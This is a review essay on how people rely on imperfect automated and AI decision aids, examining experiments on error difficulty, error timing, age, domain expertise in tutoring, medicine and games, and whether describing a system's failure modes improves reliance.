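A recent experiment did not find the expected effect on behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing that they would earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid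 at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid what the chance is worth.

| Errors seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One | $0.27 |
| Three | $0.24 |
| Five | $0.21 |
| On simple diagrams | $0.23 |
| On complex diagrams | $0.25 |

More errors lowered the bids, but the difference between simple and complex diagrams could easily be due to chance (*p* = .16). The estimate is imprecise enough that errors on simple diagrams might have lowered bids by as much as three cents more than errors on complex ones, which is about the effect of two extra errors.

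Anthis and colleagues also tested whether easy errors lower bids at least as much as two additional hard ones, and one of their two comparisons supported this. However, they allowed a margin of five cents, which is more than the amount by which two extra errors lowered bids. The comparison could therefore have supported this even if difficulty made no difference.

Participants' stated expectations of AI performance did fall slightly more after errors on simple diagrams (*p* = .036). Anthis and colleagues cite two studies with similar results, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people thought a system less accurate if it had failed on easy tasks. These findings all concern what people believed, whereas Madhavan and colleagues found that easy errors changed whether people went along with the aid.

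The difference may lie in how easily people could learn the pattern of errors. The diagrams came in order of difficulty, and participants saw a summary of the tool's results before they bid. They could see where it failed, whereas the people searching for targets had to guess how the aid was doing on hard trials. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care whether a machine's strengths match their expectations and how clearly they can see those strengths. For example, people trust a calculator's arithmetic even though it can't hold a conversation, because they know what it can and can't do. If so, errors on easy tasks reduce trust most when they leave people unsure where the next error will come. Their experiment did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn, so this remains a hypothesis.

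### Which errors people see

Losing trust in an aid matters most on hard tasks, where the aid can help most. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked 36 students to sort shapes into circles and ellipses, some of which were almost impossible to tell apart. The students worked without an aid, with one that was right 82% of the time, or with one that was right half the time. The more accurate aid helped with the difficult shapes but made little difference on the easy ones.

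The benefit depends on whether people follow the aid when it is right, and the study may understate how readily they do. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the better aid was wrong about difficult shapes. They reasoned that these students were not engaging with the task, but people who followed the aid whenever they were unsure would also have scored badly on those trials.

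Difficulty can also make people rely less on an aid. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that people tend to depend more on automation when they find a task hard, but the automation also makes more errors on hard tasks, and those errors can reduce trust if people notice them.

Whether users notice an automated partner's error depends partly on their domain knowledge. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide the handling of a machine's errors into detecting, understanding and correcting them. A user who doesn't detect an error has no reason to lose trust over it. If an aid overlooks a hairline fracture on an X-ray, an experienced radiologist may see the fracture at once, while a first-year student thinks the aid was right.

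Knowledge also affects how bad an error looks. A farmer might think it absurd for a detector to miss a deer on bare stubble but excusable in tall maize. Someone who has never driven a harvester may think the two misses equally bad. The farmer's judgement is better informed, but greater knowledge also makes more tasks seem easy, so more of the aid's errors look elementary. An expert who generalises from those errors could reject the aid's advice on the few cases where even an expert needs help.

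The harvester experiment could not test this, because participants could recognise errors without knowing about farming. In a suitable test, experts and novices would use the same aid, which would make some errors that only the experts could spot. After each trial, they would say whether they thought the aid was right.

What people hear about a task can also affect how difficult it seems. Zhang and colleagues describe a visual-search study by Schwark and colleagues in which people used an aid more often when the experimenters had labelled the task difficult, regardless of its actual difficulty.

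### The same errors at different times

*Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to errors by automated agents, suggests that errors on easy tasks and first failures both affect people because they clash with what the user believes about the machine and so stand out. The study's evidence is a correlation between trust ratings and one brain response to watching an agent err, which does not show that the clash lowers trust.

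The harvester experiment tested the timing of errors directly. Each participant in the second experiment encountered errors on one of three schedules. The numbers in the last column come from the appendix of Sanchez's dissertation.

| Schedule | First error | Last error | Errors in the last half hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Minute 2 | Minute 58 | 5 |
| First half | Minute 2 | Minute 29 | 0 |
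| Second half | Minute 32 | Minute 58 | 10 |

Trust depended more on when the errors occurred (*η²* = .30) than on whether they were false alarms or misses (*η²* = .12). People whose alarm made all its errors in the second half rated their trust about 1.3 points lower on the seven-point scale than the average of the other two groups. They also estimated the alarm's reliability 8 to 10 percentage points lower. These differences are calculated from the dissertation's statistical tables.

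Sanchez attributes the lower ratings mainly to recency, but that explanation does not fit all three groups. People who saw errors throughout the hour saw their last one at the same time as the second-half group, and saw five in the last half hour. If recent errors steadily reduced trust, this group's ratings should have been about midway between those of the other two. But they did not differ significantly from the ratings of people who had seen no errors for half an hour.

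Sanchez also offers a different explanation that fits better. The second-half group had used a perfect alarm for 30 minutes, so they may have come to expect perfection and reacted strongly when the alarm began making errors. Earlier work by Lee and Moray, which Sanchez reviews, is consistent with this. People running a simulated plant lost trust in an automatic pump when it failed after working well, but a failure that followed other failures had little effect. During a long run of failures, trust even began to rise.

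An experimenter could separate the effect of recency from that of disappointed expectations by adding a second error-free period before asking for trust ratings. Trust should recover if recency matters most, but some of the loss should remain if disappointment does.

If expectations do matter, timing and obviousness are connected. An aid seems perfect to a novice who overlooks its early errors, so the first error obvious enough to notice may come as a shock. An expert using the same aid would have seen errors from the beginning and had time to get used to them.

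Low trust after recent errors can be reasonable if the machine may have changed, for example because a sensor has become dirty. Recent events should then count for more in deciding whether to trust its next output. But a lower estimate of the alarm's past reliability was less accurate, because the alarm was right in about 95% of events over the hour on every schedule. Younger adults seem to have made this distinction, since their trust varied with the schedule but their estimates of reliability did not, whereas older adults lowered both.

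This is further evidence that trust and perceived reliability differ, although participants who trusted the alarm more also tended to think it more reliable. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability*, published online in *Human Factors* in March 2026, examines how well people estimate reliability. It covers whether estimates follow real differences in reliability, how close they come to the true figure, and how both depend on people's time with the aid and how noticeable its errors are. The harvester experiment could show only how close estimates came to the true figure, because every participant's alarm was equally reliable.

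### What people did after the errors

The group that had errors only in the second half of the hour reported the lowest trust, but it did not check the most events. People who had errors throughout checked significantly more events than people who had them only in the first half, and the second-half group's total was not notably high or low. Half an hour without errors reduced that group's total, but its members rated their trust at the end, when the errors were fresh.

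Sanchez's fitted lines show how many people were still checking alarms at the end of the hour. Each figure comes from ten people, and the lines fit the data poorly for some groups.

| Schedule | Younger, false alarms | Younger, misses | Older, false alarms | Older, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 83% | 12% | 85% | about 100% |
| First half | 60% | 13% | 66% | 81% |
| Second half | 99% | 36% | about 100% | 12% |

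When false alarms came in the second half, almost everyone was checking alarms by the end, which was sensible because nearly a third of their alarms in that half hour were false. When the false alarms stopped after the first half, most people were still checking alarms 30 minutes later. Checking fell more clearly among younger adults who had experienced misses, with the share who checked when there was no alarm dropping from 74% to 45% over the error-free half hour.

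Younger adults in the second-half group also adapted sooner. Those who got false alarms and those who got misses began to treat alarms differently after about 12 minutes of errors, compared with about 30 minutes on the other schedules. Sanchez suggests that familiarity with the system helped. A simpler possibility is that only about half of these participants were still checking alarms by minute 30. False alarms could raise that share immediately, while misses gave participants who had stopped checking no reason to resume. On the other schedules, almost everyone checked alarms at first, so a difference could appear only after the miss group had gradually stopped checking.

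### The first failure

Wickens and Xu argued in 2002 that an aid's first failure reduces trust and reliance more than later ones, especially when a long period of good performance has raised the user's expectations. Sanchez looked for this effect by comparing how many people checked just before and just after each error.

Younger adults whose automation made no errors for the first half hour showed some sign of checking more after the first error. Three more people out of ten checked alarms in the false-alarm group, and five more out of ten did in the miss group. Only one more person in each group checked when the alarm was silent. People on the other two schedules showed no consistent jump, but their first error came within two minutes, when most were already checking, so few could start.

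The result for the miss group is odd, because a missed deer is a reason to check when the system is silent, not when it gives an alarm. Perhaps the surprise made people generally more careful for a while. With ten people in a group, it could also be chance. Later errors did not produce clear jumps either, and reliance seems to have changed gradually.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people supervising a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. They varied how long people worked before the aid failed and whether that failure was the first or the second. Failures had a larger effect than correct recommendations on people's trust and on how carefully they monitored the aid.

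Even a perfectly rational user would show some of this pattern. By Laplace's rule, after 127 correct events the chance that the next one is wrong is 1 in 129. If it is wrong, the estimate nearly doubles, to 2 in 130, while another correct event would hardly have changed it. A tenth error raises the estimate by only about a tenth. To show that people overreact to a first failure, researchers would have to find a change larger than this near-doubling.

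### Age and the speed of adjustment

Older adults rated their trust about 0.8 points higher than younger adults did, but checked alarms more. Sanchez thinks the higher ratings reflect how much the alarm helped them do two demanding tasks at once. The difference in trust disappeared when the errors came in the second half, which suggests that late errors lowered trust more among older adults.

Older adults learned to respond to silence much as younger adults did. By the end of the hour, about 28% of those who had false alarms throughout were checking when the alarm was silent, compared with 75% of those who had misses. But older adults responded differently to alarms. When errors began early, those in the miss group kept checking alarms, even though every alarm before the exception error had been right.

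Sanchez concludes that older adults adjust to an aid's criterion but take longer. For alarms, the evidence comes from the schedule with errors confined to the second half, on which only 12% of the miss group still checked alarms at the end. But checking in that group had already fallen from 83% to 41% during the error-free first half hour, so they may have continued a habit that misses gave them no reason to change. A longer session with errors throughout would show whether older adults adjust slowly or whether early errors make them permanently wary of alarms.

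Other studies conflict on whether older or younger adults lose trust more easily. In an earlier experiment by Sanchez, Fisk and Rogers, older adults' trust was more sensitive to drops in reliability. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports the opposite, with younger adults lowering their trust more after automation failures (*p* = .027), and suggests that older adults may be more complacent. Complacency would not explain the harvester results, where older adults rated the alarm higher but checked its warnings more often.

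## Do people who know the subject rely on machines more appropriately?

Experts who follow an aid's advice less often than novices are not necessarily using it better, because they may be rejecting good advice along with bad. Studies of domain knowledge therefore have to separate whether people who know the subject rely less on the aid from whether they are better at telling right advice from wrong.

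In most recent experiments, people see a case and an AI's answer, then make their own decision. Researchers usually count the advice as followed if the final decision matches it. Experts rely less on the AI if they follow a smaller share of all its advice, and they discriminate better if they follow right advice more often than wrong advice by a wider margin. Researchers need to compare both figures with unaided decisions, because a person can match the advice while ignoring it.

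### Tutors who followed less advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from the online research panel Prolific. All participants first completed a training module, which taught that effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort instead of innate ability. They then read messages in which a tutor praised a student for solving a maths problem, and judged whether the praise met this standard.

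Each participant then judged five sets of 20 messages. They had no help with one set. For the other four, they saw a verdict from the language model GPT-4, either alone or with written reasons, highlighted words, or both. The researchers chose the messages so that the AI judged 16 of the 20 in each set correctly, labelled three effective messages ineffective, and labelled one ineffective message effective.

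| | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy with AI | 72% | 76% |
| Wrong advice followed | 70% | 80% |
| Right advice rejected | 18% | 11% |

Chen and colleagues report that tutors followed wrong advice 66% of the time and other participants 74%. Those averages include the set without AI, where there was no advice to follow, so the table averages only the four sets with AI.

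The tutors relied on the AI less, but they were no better at telling when it was wrong. *d′*, which measures how well an aid separates signal from noise, can also measure how well a person separates right advice from wrong. Calculated from these averages, it is about 0.4 for both groups. The tutors rejected more of both the right and the wrong advice, and because four in five of the AI's verdicts were right, this made them less accurate overall (*p* = .02). Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80%, more than either group.

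The tutors probably did not know more about the task than the others. Without AI, they did no better, and everyone had just studied the same guidelines. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22, against 39 for the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise, but did not measure either. If they are right, the study shows how people rely on AI when they consider themselves experts, whether or not they know more.

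### When researchers measure skill

Testing each person without help first avoids this problem. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports research on Alzheimer's disease. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. To measure their skill, the researchers had each player judge 40 videos without help. After a practice round with a simulated AI, the players judged another 40 videos with its advice, which was right 75% of the time.

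The researchers divided the players into three groups by their unaided scores. The figures below for how often players followed advice come from the paper's tables of agreement.

| Unaided skill | Players | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 51% | 67% | 77% | 64% |
| Middle | 33 | 68% | 74% | 77% | 40% |
| High | 9 | 88% | 88% | 91% | 20% |

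The most and least skilled players agreed with the AI about equally often (73% and 74% of the time), but the most skilled agreed with far less of its wrong advice. Tutors showed the opposite pattern, relying less on the machine without being better at telling good advice from bad.

However, the skilled players may not have been using the advice at all. Someone who is right 88% of the time and never looks at the AI will still agree with about 88% of its right answers and about 12% of its wrong ones. The most skilled group came close to those figures. Their knowledge protected them from bad advice, but their accuracy was the same with the AI as without it. The least skilled players' accuracy rose by 16 percentage points with the AI, though it would have risen more if they had followed the AI every time.

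### Having a judgement to compare

A person's own answer helps to reveal an aid's errors because a disagreement is a warning that one of them is wrong. How much it reveals depends on the person's accuracy. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability *h*, the aid is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the aid is the one in error is

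*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

Based on the accuracies in the Stall Catchers experiment, the chance that the AI is wrong when it disagrees with a player is 26% for the low group, 41% for the middle group and 71% for the high group. A player in the low group learns almost nothing from a disagreement, because the AI was wrong 25% of the time overall. A player in the high group should usually keep their own answer. A player in the middle group should usually accept the AI's answer, but the odds are close enough that a strong reason to doubt the AI could justify overriding it.

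This may be why the middle group's results were so mixed. With the AI, 20 of its 33 players improved and 11 got worse. Chance would also produce many such changes, since two scores based on 40 videos each can easily differ by 10 percentage points even if a player's skill stays the same.

The calculation fails if people and the aid find the same cases hard, because people's own judgement is then least reliable when the aid is wrong. In the tutoring study, participants working without AI made the same mistake as the AI on more than half of the messages it got wrong, but erred on only about a quarter of the others.

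Quiz players were in a better position in an experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran tournaments for 23 people who had, on average, about three years of competitive quiz experience. On some questions, each team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw answers from two AI systems, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

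The teams' first answers were correct 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. A randomly chosen AI answer was correct 59% of the time. Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer on 3.9% of opportunities, and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain, because the same table gives the rate of adopting correct AI answers as 94.4%, which implies a failure rate of 5.6% rather than 3.9%.

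These rates are far lower than those in the tutoring study, but the difference may have little to do with expertise. A quiz player who cannot recall a name may recognise it on the screen, whereas seeing the word "effective" beside a message does not make the message's quality easier to judge. The quiz players also had two AI answers to compare, and their study had no novice group.

A team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using the AI. Some strong teams ignored too much good advice, some weak ones accepted too much bad advice, and teams in the middle had the best balance. When one of the AI systems agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer from the other system 64.5% of the time. Teams did improve with practice. When the two systems disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

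A self-rating is a weaker measure of knowledge than a test or years of practice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants rated from 1 to 5 how familiar they were with assessing used-car prices. The researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers, so the range of knowledge was narrow. People who rated themselves higher did not make more correct decisions overall (*p* = .766), but they overrode more of the AI's wrong advice (*p* = .025).

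The two results could mean that self-rated experts also overrode more correct advice, which would cancel the benefit. They could also reflect a small gain in judgement. The extra overrides of wrong advice would raise overall accuracy by only about one percentage point for each standard deviation of self-rated expertise, and the experiment was not precise enough to detect a change that small.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

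Many comparisons of experts and novices come from medicine, where training and years of practice indicate knowledge more clearly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the best-known, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

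| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

The three groups of radiologists did equally well when the suggestions were right, so a trial with an almost perfect aid would have found no advantage in experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced got more than half of their ratings wrong.

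A more recent experiment found much stronger protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was right for half the residents and wrong for the other half. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging rotation.

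When the AI's estimate was wrong, the early residents' correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77% to 45%, while the advanced residents' barely changed, from 91% to 89%. The advanced residents also matched their trust more closely to the AI's accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. The early residents' medians were 4 and 3.

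The task was easier in one respect than reading real scans, because the descriptions already stated what the images showed. The wrong estimates were also at least 33 percentage points from the right ones, so a resident who understood the description could see that the number did not fit. Dratsch's radiologists had to find and interpret the signs themselves, which may be why wrong suggestions misled them so much more.

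*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, found a similar weakness in students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points among both students and all participants together. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points among all participants, but by 9.6 points among students.

Experienced clinicians can have the opposite problem of rejecting good advice. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors of ear medicine, five senior residents and five junior residents to diagnose 100 images. Three months later, the same doctors diagnosed the images again with help from an AI that got 95 of them right. Without AI, the professors were 79% accurate, the senior residents 65% and the junior residents 54%. With AI, the senior residents reached 94% and the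 professors 90%.

The paper reports how often clinicians accepted advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, but not how often that advice was right. Its counts narrow the possible range, because the AI was wrong about only five images.

| When the AI contradicted the first diagnosis | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76–79% | 90–94% | 82–85% |
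| Wrong advice rejected | 85–87% | 74–80% | 47–64% |

The professors seem to have been the best at rejecting wrong advice but the worst at accepting right advice. The AI was wrong in only about one in five of the cases where it contradicted them, so rejecting right advice did more damage. With a less accurate AI, the same habits could have put them ahead. The comparison is fragile, though, because there were only three professors and the figures for wrong advice rest on 13 to 25 decisions in each group.

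Experts in another study were no better at resisting wrong advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) showed 22 endoscopists videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can develop into cancer. Among those who judged each video first without AI and then with it, wrong advice led experts to give up a right answer in 5 of 18 cases (28%) and non-experts in 15 of 52 (29%). Right advice led experts to correct a wrong answer in 16 of 57 cases (28%) and non-experts in 70 of 183 (38%). There were only four experts, and the difference in correction rates could be due to chance.

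Reviews of the wider literature are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 34 studies that examined clinicians' expertise. AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine of them, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. An earlier version, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found 11 studies of whether clinicians followed the AI's advice. Experts followed it less often than novices in four, and the other seven found no clear relationship between expertise and following the advice.

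There is no general rule that experts rely less on machines, but there is better evidence that they resist wrong advice, at least when they are measurably better at the task and the case contains information that lets them see the error. Whether this resistance makes them more accurate with the aid depends on how much correct advice they also reject.

### Do experts and novices fall for different errors?

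Most of these experiments group all wrong advice together, which hides any difference between false alarms and misses. In the tutoring study, for example, three of the AI's nine "ineffective" verdicts in each set were wrong, but only one of its 11 "effective" verdicts was. A participant with good judgement would have checked the "ineffective" verdicts more carefully, but Chen and colleagues did not analyse the two kinds of verdict separately.

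In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) examined false alarms in isolation. Nine radiologists read 20 scans for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the arteries of the brain, once with AI and once without. On half the scans, the AI had marked at least one healthy structure as an aneurysm.

The least experienced readers, residents with a year or less of training in brain imaging, rated these healthy structures as certainly free of aneurysm 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with the false marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% among board-certified radiologists and stayed at 63% among specialists in brain imaging.

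The AI also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The specialists had little room to improve. Accepting nearly every mark therefore gave novices a large benefit but also many false suspicions. Kim and colleagues did not test how readers respond when the AI misses an aneurysm.

The breast-imaging experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues tested errors in both directions. The wrong estimates were too low for malignant cases, which resembles a miss, and too high for benign cases, which resembles a false alarm. The table shows the share of correct decisions about what to do next. Each figure is based on 25 decisions.

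| | Early residents, right estimate | Early residents, wrong estimate | Advanced residents, right estimate | Advanced residents, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Malignant (wrong estimate too low)** | 92% | 48% | 88% | 96% |
| **Benign (wrong estimate too high)** | 76% | 48% | 96% | 92% |

The early residents did badly with both kinds of error, while the advanced residents resisted both. The early residents' accuracy fell further when the AI underestimated a cancer, but chance could easily produce that difference in so small a sample. In a statistical model of all the wrong estimates, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found no detectable difference between benign and malignant cases in how often residents adopted the AI's error.

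Experts can be misled by false alarms in some settings. Yi and colleagues report that some of their professors correctly saw that an ear had no fluid behind the eardrum, then changed their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis. With AI, the professors wrongly diagnosed fluid more often than either group of residents. Kim and colleagues found the reverse with brain scans, though each study had only three people in its most expert group.

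Asking which mistakes a person makes without help may be a more useful way to combine the two factors. Inkpen and colleagues tested this by giving each player one of three versions of their AI, each correct on 30 of 40 videos. The versions differed in their balance of false alarms (calling a flowing vessel stalled) and misses (calling a stalled vessel flowing). The last two columns cover only players of intermediate skill.

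| Version | Misses, of 20 stalled vessels | False alarms, of 20 flowing vessels | Accuracy alone and with AI | Players who beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly misses | 9 | 1 | 68%, then 72% | 5 of 13 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 66%, then 70% | 2 of 12 |
| Mostly false alarms | 1 | 9 | 70%, then 80% | 6 of 8 |

Players of middling skill gained most from the version whose errors were mostly false alarms. Without help, players as a whole recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. Inkpen and colleagues explain that this version made up for the players' weakness with stalled vessels and erred mostly on flowing vessels, where players were good enough to reject its wrong advice. Across all skill levels, players followed about 32% of the wrong advice from this version, compared with 52% from the version whose errors were mostly misses.

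The version used made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the most and least skilled players. The least skilled made about as many errors on one kind of vessel as on the other, so neither version suited them better. The most skilled hardly needed the advice, and there were only nine of them.

The players may do better on flowing vessels partly out of habit. In the original game, flowing vessels are four times as common as stalled ones, so regular players have good reason to answer "flowing" when in doubt. A player who always answered "flowing" would be right about every flowing vessel and wrong about every stalled one. An AI that often signals a stall could help by counteracting this habit, even if players were no better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones.

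The evidence for matching an aid to its users is also weaker than the table suggests. Only eight players of middling skill used the best version. The significant effect of version in this group (*p* = .043) comes from a test that averages accuracy with and without AI, so it does not show that one version improved accuracy more than another. Across all 58 players, the version made no significant difference.

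If the principle holds, a designer cannot choose a criterion based only on the user's expertise. Two experts may need opposite settings if one tends to miss hazards and the other tends to report hazards that aren't there. A short test without the aid would show which errors each person makes.

### Self-confidence against trust

People also need to know how good their own judgement is. In 1994 Lee and Moray proposed that operators of automatic equipment weigh their trust in the machine against confidence in their own ability. They tend to leave the machine in control when their trust is higher and take over when their self-confidence is higher. An expert and a novice who trust an aid equally may use it differently because the expert is more self-confident.

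Greater self-confidence improves reliance only if the expert's judgement is better. Experts in the Barrett's study were more confident than non-experts regardless of how well they performed. Roser and colleagues suggest this confidence made them favour their own judgement over the AI's. The AI also raised everyone's confidence. When participants then worked without it, their confidence dropped but their accuracy did not, so confidence was a poor guide to performance.

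The ratings from the Stall Catchers experiment fit Lee and Moray's account. Of the 30 players who became more accurate with AI and completed the survey, 16 rated the AI's performance above their own and three rated it below. Of the 11 who became less accurate, one rated the AI above themselves and five rated it below. But players gave these ratings after using the AI, so those who found it helpful may have rated it higher for that reason.

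Expertise can lower trust even when nothing is wrong with the advice. Inkpen and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received advice on chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all of it, but some doctors believed it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not.

Users need more than an accurate comparison of overall ability to decide when to rely on a machine. The ear professors were right 79% of the time and their AI 95%, so a professor who compared only those figures would always defer to the AI. Yet the professors' final diagnosis was right in 11 of the 26 cases in which they rejected its advice. To reject the advice only in those 11 cases, they would have needed to know when their own judgement was strong. The advanced breast-imaging residents came closest to this,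 as their confidence in the AI's estimate fell sharply when the estimate was wrong.

People do not always learn where an aid fails by using it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study, reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

### Knowing what an error costs

Someone who knows the work also better understands the consequences of a mistake. That may be why farmers checked more of the harvester's alarms than students did, and why Riley's pilots, who had little at stake, kept using faulty automation.

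The radiologists in the aneurysm study overwhelmingly agreed that an AI should find as many aneurysms as possible, even if that causes false alarms, because missing one could be so serious. It can therefore be reasonable to act on a mark that is probably wrong. If a radiologist thinks there is a 5% chance that a mark shows an aneurysm, recommending another scan is justified when missing an aneurysm would be more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. The inexperienced readers recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of their 30 ratings of falsely marked structures, compared with 9 without AI. They may have made some of those recommendations more out of caution than because they believed the AI.

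Legal consequences can have the same effect. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's marks even when they doubted there was an aneurysm, because of what might happen if they were wrong. An experiment that recorded only their recommendations would count this as over-reliance, even though they had correctly judged the marks to be doubtful.

Knowing how harmful different errors are can also lead experts to rely too much on a machine when it flags nothing. Many of the radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had set the software to miss as few aneurysms as possible, and they worried little about any it might have missed. Their reasoning about the manufacturer's priorities was sensible, but they could not infer from it how many aneurysms the software missed.

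## Does it help to know how the machine fails?

The radiologists who assumed that an aneurysm detector rarely missed anything were guessing, when its manufacturer could have told them how often it did. Domain knowledge takes years to build up, but a designer can supply some system knowledge in a sentence. Most of the ways researchers have tried to supply it changed how much people trusted or followed an aid, but there is little evidence that they made decisions more accurate.

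### Telling users about false alarms

The mine-search experiment in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* directly tested whether it helps to tell users about a system's false-alarm rate. The recognition system was equally sensitive and reliable at both of its settings, but it gave false alarms on 12% of the sonar images without a mine at one setting and on 24% at the other. Before each block of trials, the researchers told half of the 70 participants the false-alarm rate and whether it was high or low. The other half knew only that the system was imperfect and that its false-alarm rate could change.

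Informed participants trusted the system more (*p* = .040, *η²* = .06), but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. Nobody received feedback during these blocks, so the extra trust did not come from learning how often the system was right.

The information also affected how people reacted when the setting changed. The researchers measured each person's bias on a scale where zero is neutral and higher values mean more reluctance to report a mine.

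| | 12% false alarms | 24% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Not informed | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Informed | 1.12 | 1.09 |

Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the system did, while informed participants hardly changed (*p* = .021 for the difference). The researchers consider the steadier response better because mines were equally common in both blocks. An ideal user would have reported about as many mines in each block, by doubting "mine" reports more and "no mine" reports less at the 24% setting. But all four averages are well above zero, so participants were generally too reluctant to report mines. The extra alarms moved the uninformed group slightly closer to neutral, so the informed group's steadiness alone does not show that it relied on the system more appropriately.

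Neither group gained much from the system. After some practice, participants were right 84% of the time without it, compared with 81% and 82% with it. Someone who was as accurate as the system, made mistakes on different images and weighed its reports correctly would have been right about 90% of the time.

The wording of the message may partly explain this result. The printed script gives the false-alarm rate as 24% "of the trials", but it was 24% of the images without a mine, or 12% of all trials. The script also seems to pair the higher false-alarm rate with detecting fewer mines, when the system detected more. This may be a mistake only in the printed version, but if the experimenters read it aloud, they told informed participants the opposite of the real trade-off.

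Participants could not have known how much to trust a particular alarm from the false-alarm rate alone, even a correct one, because that also depends on how common mines are. The researchers suggest that future studies tell users what share of alarms are correct, which is closer to what a user needs when an alarm sounds.

### Descriptions and experience

People often start using a machine knowing only what they have read in a sales brochure or heard from a colleague. Mayer and colleagues examined how much such descriptions affect expectations. In their first study, 53 students said they expected automated systems in general to work properly about 89% of the time. The students then read a description of a warehouse system. Those who read that it was a proven product expected it to work 95% of the time, and those who read that it was an untested prototype expected 72%.

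The third study tested whether descriptions also change behaviour. Sixty younger and sixty older adults managed a simulated warehouse, matching incoming packages to a list while an aid signalled when each truck was full. They could look inside a truck by holding down a key, but this hid the package task. The aid was correct for 90% of the trucks in each of the first three 20-minute blocks. Its errors were all false alarms for half the participants and all misses for the other half.

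One third of the participants read that the aid was an industry leader and would make no errors. Another third read that it was a prototype and would make some errors. The rest were told that it was very reliable but could err, and what a false alarm and a miss would be. Only this last description gave true information about how the aid could fail, while the other two created expectations about a fictional product.

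In the first block, younger adults relied on the aid without looking 58% of the time if they had read the flattering description and 40.5% if they had read about the prototype. Those who had learned about both kinds of error relied on it least, at 35%. By the second block, the differences were no longer significant. Mayer and colleagues conclude that participants were by then judging the aid by their experience with it instead of by the description.

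The evidence that the description's effect fades with experience is good for alarms but weaker for silence. Among younger adults, the *F* value for its effect on reliance on alarms fell from 3.77 in the first block to 0.70 in the third, while the value for reliance on silence fell only from 3.20 to 2.43 (*p* = .10). Participants also learned to treat alarms according to how often they were right, but showed no sign of learning this for silence. A description's effect may last longer where people learn less from experience, though the study did not test this.

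The effect of the flattering and unflattering descriptions was less clear among older adults, whose reliance on the aid differed by only about five percentage points between the two. But older adults who were told about false alarms and misses relied on the aid 21 points less than those who read the flattering description. Mayer and colleagues suggest that older adults are less susceptible to descriptions, but they analysed the two age groups separately and did not test whether the effects differed between them.

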